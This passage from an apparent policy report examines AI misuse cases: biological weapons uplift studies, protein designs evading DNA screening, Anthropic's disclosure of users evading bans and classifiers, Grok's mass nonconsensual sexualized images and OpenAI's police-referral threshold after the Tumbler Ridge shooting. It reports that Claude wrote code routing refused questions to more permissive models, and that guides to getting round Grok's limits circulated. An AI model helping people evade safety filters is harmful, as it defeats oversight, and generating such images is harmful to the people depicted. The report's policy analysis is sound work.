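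Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Many safety assessments assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warned that this assumption may create a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skill, but it is only one case, and it involved chemistry rather than biology. Active Site's trial is better evidence about typical novices, most of whom failed with or without a chatbot, but weaker evidence about unusually persistent people. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have surpassed.

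Concern has also shifted from novices to trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic wrote that it could not give the same assurance about its current models. Trials with novices cannot establish how much these models would help trained scientists, who already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

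In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on chat transcripts shared by scientists, in which leading chatbots gave detailed answers about biological attacks. Like the MIT exercise, the transcripts were good evidence that safeguards had gaps but poor evidence of uplift.

### The Paraphrase project

Anyone who wants to build a dangerous agent from synthetic DNA usually has to buy the DNA from a supplier, and many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI protein design tools could defeat this check. They called it the Paraphrase Project because the tools could rewrite a known harmful protein so that screening software no longer recognized it.

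The team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on computers and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of the variants. The team did not make any of the proteins, so it could only estimate which variants would still be harmful.

Wittmann and colleagues then followed a version of coordinated disclosure, alerting US officials and the makers of the screening software and working with those companies on patches. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* appeared in *Science* only in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

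The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, controls access to the paper's sensitive data and code. It reviews each request and sets stricter conditions for the more dangerous material. Officials had promised a similar system for the bird flu papers in 2011, but they had to design it during a public dispute.

The project also had advantages that Fouchier and Kawaoka lacked. A fix existed, only a few companies had to implement it, and several of their scientists became co-authors of the paper. But none of this obliged DNA suppliers to use the improved software, or to screen at all.

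That gap was already a political issue. On December 17, 2025, eleven weeks after the paper came out, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity. *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025) quotes the subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, as saying that the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate. Rapid progress in AI could have prompted such a hearing even without Microsoft's paper.

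In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* quotes their warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons could "meaningfully erode". Such a law would mainly burden DNA suppliers rather than AI companies, though major suppliers have also endorsed legislation.

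The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5, 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, analyzed in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also red-team the software. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

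The Paraphrase paper cannot have started this process, because President Trump had ordered a new screening policy in May 2025, five months before the paper appeared. The White House missed his deadline by 15 months. The project may have influenced details such as the red-teaming requirement, but the timing does not prove that it did. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed the political momentum behind screening to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to the whole market. NTI wants the final law to authorize NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, where Microsoft's researchers found it weak.

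### Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and said it was not alleging that they intended harm. In each case, the scientists had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from certain regions. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

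The case that received the most attention began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help develop vaccines, but this project was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. It banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developer described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

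In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu experiments. Classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models had given mainly clerical help.

Anthropic's safeguards did not stop most of the work in the other three cases, although several headlines said the company had "blocked" the misuse. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the application focused on weakening a virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned accounts afterward and concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological capabilities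 only to verified users.

Anthropic's disclosure also includes a broader review of 30 days of activity linked to what the company called adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. This gives a rough idea of how common such work is among the users Anthropic could identify, but it does not show how much Claude helped them. The company said its cases were not evidence that Claude was making a biological threat imminent.

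Outsiders can hardly check any of this, because Anthropic withheld the details other scientists would need to judge the research. The company also had interests at stake, since it was planning to sell shares to the public that fall (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Still, a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would have had little reason to describe three cases they failed to block.

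Many who responded were more certain about intent than Anthropic was. Volz quoted Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the report before its release, told the same newspaper that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, wrote that threat actors had used Anthropic's models to try to develop bioweapons. By contrast, Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that the company was not alleging any intent to cause harm.

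The political effect is hard to isolate because the report came out during wider alarm about AI. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Gonzalez reported that the biological cases added to calls for Washington to halt the rapid advance of AI. On the day of publication, Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, and he called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI, according to Common Dreams. But he and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced their proposal to ban superintelligent AI the week before.

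Other lawmakers gave different reasons for acting. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked a burst of bipartisan proposals that week to warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill for federal testing of AI systems, and their letter cited AI agents that had hacked public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

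## Grok's undressed images and the law on nudification

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. Small websites had long offered them, but in the last days of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that they could get similar images by replying to a woman's photo with a short request to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The images appeared publicly on X, unlike the conversations in Anthropic's biological cases, so researchers and journalists could collect and count them within days.

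Grok is a general-purpose chatbot rather than an app built for nudification, so its case fits Hoffmann's definition of misuse, although some critics would place it nearer the boundary of that definition. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that xAI's guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

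### From December 29 to February 3

On December 29, X launched a feature for editing images with Grok, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Users could alter a stranger's photo with a prompt such as "put her in a bikini". Demand jumped after Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini, and Grok was soon making nearly 600,000 images of all kinds a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

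X first responded by warning its users, but it left the feature on. At the start of January, its safety account announced that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

On Monday, January 5, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and gave it until Friday, January 9, to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. By Tuesday, the Associated Press was describing a worldwide reaction (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). X answered Ofcom by the deadline, and on January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images.

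Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

Several countries banned Grok in the same weeks, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26. On February 3 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began examining whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully.

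X changed its product nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, before any of these investigations had reached a finding. Nobody outside the company can say how much the change was due to Ofcom, the national bans or the bad publicity.

The changes only partly worked. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update from the nonprofit research group AI Forensics, found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. X announced its wider restrictions on January 14, so the earlier limit to subscribers probably explains some of the drop. The New York Times found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither set of limits applied to Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics could make far more explicit images than on X.

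Problems on the website continued for months. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. The same week, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that the deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's fixes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

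### Counting the images

Researchers published the first measurements while the images were still spreading. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported AI Forensics' results on January 5. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Later in January, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, each estimated a total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported both estimates. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of Grok conversations, followed in November.

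| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud for AI Forensics | 20,000 images, December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh, in Bloomberg | Images Grok posted on X over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or nudifying |
| The New York Times (2026) | 525,000 images, January 1 to 7 | 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
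| CCDH, in The Decoder | 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million in total |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | About 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated images | About 3% produced nonconsensual sexualized images |

The three counts agree fairly well. They average roughly 160,000, 200,000 and 270,000 images a day, although the New York Times counted only images of women, while CCDH also counted those of men and children. At the height of the episode, Grok was almost certainly posting well over 100,000 sexualized images a day on X.

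The number of these images that were abusive is much less certain. A picture of someone in minimal attire may show a willing adult who edited her own photo. CCDH acknowledged that it had not seen the original photos or the prompts and could not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. AI Forensics has the best early evidence on this point, because it also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, without filtering them by content. Its policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that 95% of those posts were replies to somebody else's post. Most users were therefore unlikely to be editing pictures of themselves, but the figure covers every kind of request, including harmless ones.

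The November study looked for sexualized images made without the subject's consent, which is probably the main reason its figure is so much lower than the others. It may also cover a different period. The study found such images throughout the months it covered and concluded that the problem was systemic. The targets were mostly women, and many were not celebrities.

AI Forensics' sample began four days before X launched the editing feature. Its 53% figure therefore combines images from before and after the launch, so it can't be used to measure how much difference the feature made.

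The figures for children need the most care. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and not all of those images were necessarily sexual. CCDH used an OpenAI model to sort its sample and then checked every image of a child by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. It found 101 sexualized images of children among the 20,000 and scaled them up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few such images, chance alone could put the true total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. By December, Vergnolle was writing that users had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This wording presented an estimate as a minimum and applied a legal category to images that appeared to depict children.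 Even the low end of the range would be a very serious harm. Of the 101 images, 29 were still online on January 15.

All five measurements cover only what Grok did on X. They miss some of the worst material because they exclude its app and website, where people made images in private. They also can't establish uplift, because nobody knows how many of these users would otherwise have gone to a nudification site. Unlike those sites, Grok published the result directly under the woman's post, where her followers could see it.

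### The investigations and the chatbot gap

Ofcom could investigate X because people share content with one another there. Whether the Online Safety Act covers Grok's separate website and app depends on their features. In an update on February 3, Ofcom (2026) said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. An image made without an internet search generally falls outside the Act unless users can share it on the service or it is pornographic. For pornography, the main duty is to check users' ages.

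Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, though it was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. The limits that X introduced in January had roughly the same scope as the law, covering X, which Ofcom could investigate for these images, but not the standalone service. That may be a coincidence, since most of the bad publicity was also about X.

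The government knew about the problem before the scandal. On December 3, 2025, almost four weeks before X launched the editing feature, the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026. It lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, described this as only laying the groundwork. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) was therefore premature in reporting that the Act required chatbots like Grok to protect users from illegal content.

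Ministers have not yet used the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on December 8, 2026, which runs until January 26, 2027, and promised regulations later in 2027. The gap Ofcom described in February 2026 will therefore stay open for well over a year after the scandal began.

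X and Musk objected that the regulators' response was censorship. Ofcom replied in its January announcement that it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It judges whether a company has taken appropriate steps against content that is already illegal in Britain, and X remains free to show the same content elsewhere. This answers the objection well for a fine or a risk assessment, but less well for the strongest measure available, a court order to block X in the UK, which would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom acknowledged that such blocks could affect freedom of expression and said it was unlikely to seek them routinely.

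The investigation has moved slowly. In February and March, Ofcom tested X and Grok through accounts it controlled, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that X had fixed a flaw investigators found in how it kept pornography from children, which was unrelated to the Grok reports. By then, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had issued no provisional findings or fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

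Ofcom has asked for powers to act faster. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from the regulator's head of online safety, suggested that Parliament let Ofcom require companies to take interim action in urgent cases. He also proposed letting Ofcom apply for an interim court order once it had grounds to suspect a breach. Ofcom must currently show that a breach is likely, which takes almost as much evidence as a full order. These powers would have been useful in the first week of January. They would also strengthen the censorship objection, because Ofcom could restrict a service before anyone had established that it broke the law.

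The European Commission has not reached a decision either. It is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it. If she is right, the Commission had grounds to question X's reports before anyone used Grok to make undressed images of strangers.

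X faces a €120 million fine under the same law for its blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge to that fine. A Commission spokesman answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens. The dispute does not concern Grok, but it suggests that a penalty over Grok would also meet US opposition. According to Clubic, SpaceX, another Musk company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing to go public.

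### Whether the scandal produced the new laws

Most of Britain's action against nudification was under way before the Grok scandal, after years of evidence about nudification apps. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI, was already a crime, as was possessing sexual images of children, real or artificial. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, became a crime on February 6, so soon after the scandal that lawmakers had almost certainly prepared the change beforehand. Ofcom had also already fined a nudification site for lacking proper age checks.

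The Crime and Policing Act began as a 2025 bill, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under the Act, making, possessing or supplying a nudification tool is a crime, and platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* notes that the government had announced several of the Act's online safety measures during 2025. The Grok images may have strengthened support for these measures and helped get the chatbot power into the final text, but the government already had proposals to build on, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

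The scandal probably mattered more in the EU. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay some requirements. In March 2026, two months after the scandal, members of the European Parliament sought to add a ban on nudification systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed to the ban in May. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers leading the negotiations, said in June that he was proud Parliament had "fought for the ban", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the final law appeared on July 24, and the ban took effect on December 2.

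The ban's timing and scope both fit a response to Grok. It covers systems designed to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Lawmakers concerned only with dedicated nudification apps would have had little need to include the second category. However, the EU's lawmakers could act this quickly only because a bill amending the AI Act was already before them.

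The AI Act ban may not cover everything Grok's users did. It applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without explicit consent, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini could humiliate her and still fall outside that wording. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 54.1% of the nonconsensual requests asked for a sexualized outfit and 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, with some asking for both.

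Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule and would rather see it enforce existing ones. Her case is strong for X, since the Digital Services Act already applied, but weaker for the nudification sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that the strongest duties in EU law apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often based offshore. They searched 200 such sites for members of the European Parliament and reported that one in six women members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They found manipulated images online for only eight members, all women. Many of the other cases were search records or pages that linked a member's name to a nudification tool.

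Violations of the new ban can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) describes research that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge any law, but the sites had more than four months' notice, and only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of such tools. Working through these companies may prove more effective than pursuing each offshore site in turn.

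## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and when AI companies call the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to her former school, where she killed a teacher's aide, five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then herself. Ten days later, the public learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over violent messages and had not told the police.

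Unlike Grok's images on X, ChatGPT conversations are private, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI, leaks and lawsuits for most of what they know about this case.

### The banned account

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company required before contacting the authorities.

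The Wall Street Journal revealed that the decision had been contentious within OpenAI. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the American law firm Edelson. OpenAI's threshold for contacting police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also argued that reporting users too readily could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

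OpenAI was free to choose its own threshold for calling the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities when they detect potentially dangerous behavior.

The province says OpenAI staff attended a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. The staff asked for a police contact the following day. By the evening of February 20, OpenAI had confirmed the ban to reporters (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The next day the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating the attack, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it only after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

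Once the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

### Canada's response and the revised rule

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on February 24. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said afterward that the government would impose changes if they were not "forthcoming very quickly", The Logic reported. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

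She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its rule for contacting the police "several months ago", and that under the new rule it would have reported the June account. Global News asked when the rule had changed and got no answer. If it changed before the February 10 shooting, the change was not a response to the shooting, and OpenAI apparently never rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old rule.

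OpenAI changed its public wording on when it contacts the police. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer a case to them if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as the journalist Al-Sibai reported. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, drops "may" and "serious physical", stating that "we notify law enforcement" when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI also explains that a user who "may not explicitly discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack can still pose an imminent risk. This last change is probably the most important, since reviewers who wait for a target and a date will miss most people who are still only fantasizing about violence.

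On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September, but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company also said ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

The government introduced its own measure, the Safe Social Media Act or Bill C-34, on June 10, four months after the shooting. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products encourage violence or self-harm, and have emergency measures for users in crisis. *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, says companies would also have to describe any procedures for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use them. The summary lists no general duty to alert the police.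 But a new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should do so, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

Ottawa had tried to legislate on online harms before the shooting. It introduced a bill in 2024, which failed to pass, and ministers were already considering new legislation on online harms and privacy when they met OpenAI. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that the 2024 bill focused on social media, so the shooting is more likely to have influenced the new bill's chatbot duties than its other parts. The new bill's most prominent measure, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, would not have applied to the attacker, who was 17 when OpenAI banned her.

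The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had cited Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill in committee. Regulations that have not yet been drafted would set much of the detail.

### Why an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people

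Very few chatbot users will ever attack anyone, so attackers are hard to pick out even with a good detector. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 100 of them will carry out an attack this year and reveal signs of it in their conversations. If a detector flags 90% of these attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 attackers and about 500,000 other people. Only one flag in roughly 5,600 would be correct.

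The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of users who are attackers, s is the share of attackers the detector flags, and f is the share of other users it flags by mistake. When p is much smaller than f, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, even if s is close to 100%.

Human reviewers can dismiss most of the false alarms, but they still need a threshold for calling the police. The next table applies three possible thresholds to the same 500 million users. The percentages of attackers caught and the error rates are again assumed.

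| Threshold for calling the police | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 30%; reports 1 in 1,000,000 others) | 30 | 70 | 500 |
| Middle (catches 60%; reports 1 in 100,000 others) | 60 | 40 | 5,000 |
| Low (catches 90%; reports 1 in 1,000 others) | 90 | 10 | 500,000 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 30 more attackers, with 150 additional false reports for each attacker caught. Moving to the low threshold catches another 30, but with 16,500 additional false reports for each. Somebody could reasonably support the first change and oppose the second.

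OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months would come to about 800 a year, which is much closer to the strict row than to the others. OpenAI has not published how many referrals led the police to a real danger, so this comparison can't be used to judge their accuracy. The example also simplifies by sorting people into attackers and everyone else, so some of the "false" reports would concern people who had made serious threats or needed urgent help.

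The calculation is a strong argument against sending every automated flag to the police, but a much weaker defense of OpenAI's decision in June 2025. By then the detector had flagged the account, human reviewers had examined it, and about a dozen employees had disagreed about it. The relevant base rate was the share of dangerous people among users whose accounts got that far, which must be far higher than among all users. Only OpenAI knows how many such accounts there were. If there were a few hundred a year, it could have reported them all without flooding the police.

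### The Raine lawsuit and the suicide estimate

OpenAI's rule on police referrals first drew wide attention after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16, sued the company in California, blaming ChatGPT, which they called a "suicide coach". OpenAI responded with a post announcing new safety measures, which also said that staff reviewed some conversations and might report threats against others to the police. Many users were furious to learn this, Al-Sibai reported.

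Congress held a hearing in September, and OpenAI introduced parental controls by the end of that month. The controls let parents link their account to their teenager's and, in rare cases, receive a warning if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

On October 27, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this meant roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change the figure considerably.

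It is hard to trace any comparable change to this number. The hearing and the parental controls came before it, and OpenAI released it in a post about improvements it had already made to its model. One family's lawsuit seems to have influenced lawmakers and the company more than an estimate covering over a million people. This fits psychological research on how strongly individual stories affect people, but there are also more ordinary reasons. The lawsuit accused a particular company of particular failures and quoted what its chatbot had said to a boy who died. The estimate included many users who would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it did not measure how often the chatbot made users' distress worse.

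The share of a detector's flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the detector from the earlier example looked for suicidal planning instead of future attackers. The estimated 0.15% of the 500 million users would be 750,000 people. The detector would correctly flag 675,000 of them and wrongly flag about 499,000 other users. With the same error rates, about 57% of its flags would be right, compared with about 0.02% for attackers, because suicidal planning is thousands of times more common.

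Mistakenly offering help also does less harm than mistakenly calling the police, because a user can ignore a helpline number but not an officer at the door. OpenAI can therefore set a much lower threshold for offering help. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI directs suicidal users to professional help instead of reporting them to the police. Bill C-34 would require chatbots to point users who express thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others toward human support.

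### Whether companies should report more

Victims' families sued OpenAI on April 29, 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he was "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. Witnesses filed 30 more suits in September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for them because it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

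The province then filed its own suit in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to call the police. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that the company rejected two recommendations to call the police. OpenAI maintains that its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. The courts have not settled who is right, and British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

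The families' case does not depend on OpenAI being able to predict the attack. A company that bans someone for violent messages has already concluded that something is wrong. If it tells nobody, the person can open another account, as this attacker did, and nobody who could look into their circumstances learns of the messages. In this case, the police could have combined the messages with what they already knew about the attacker.

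Police had visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had once seized guns there. This makes it less certain that another warning would have changed anything, especially eight months before the attack. American prosecutors have charged a man with helping her, and allege that the two prepared the shooting in messages that began in November 2025. But a relative said that the police returned the seized guns only about a month before the shooting, and a report from OpenAI on file might have affected that decision.

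Privacy advocates worry more about the millions of other users. The law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that low reporting standards could expose people to police investigations "or worse" over things they wrote in private. He also doubted that a reporting duty would stop at chatbots, since technology companies also handle email, text messages and stored documents. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, said compulsory reporting would raise concerns under the country's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and preferred rules on how companies design chatbots.

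These objections apply most strongly to a legal duty with a low threshold. They are less persuasive against reporting a small number of accounts that trained reviewers consider dangerous, which OpenAI now says it does. Geist himself accepted that, in hindsight, reporting the account to the police would have been better than only banning it. He wanted companies to publish their standards and how many disclosures they make to the police each year, so that governments could judge whether the threshold was too strict.

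Bill C-34 would require much of this, but for now OpenAI decides what to release. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of reports the company made to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but not the number of users it reported to the police for threatening violence.

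## Anthropic's announcements of AI hacking in 2025 and 2026

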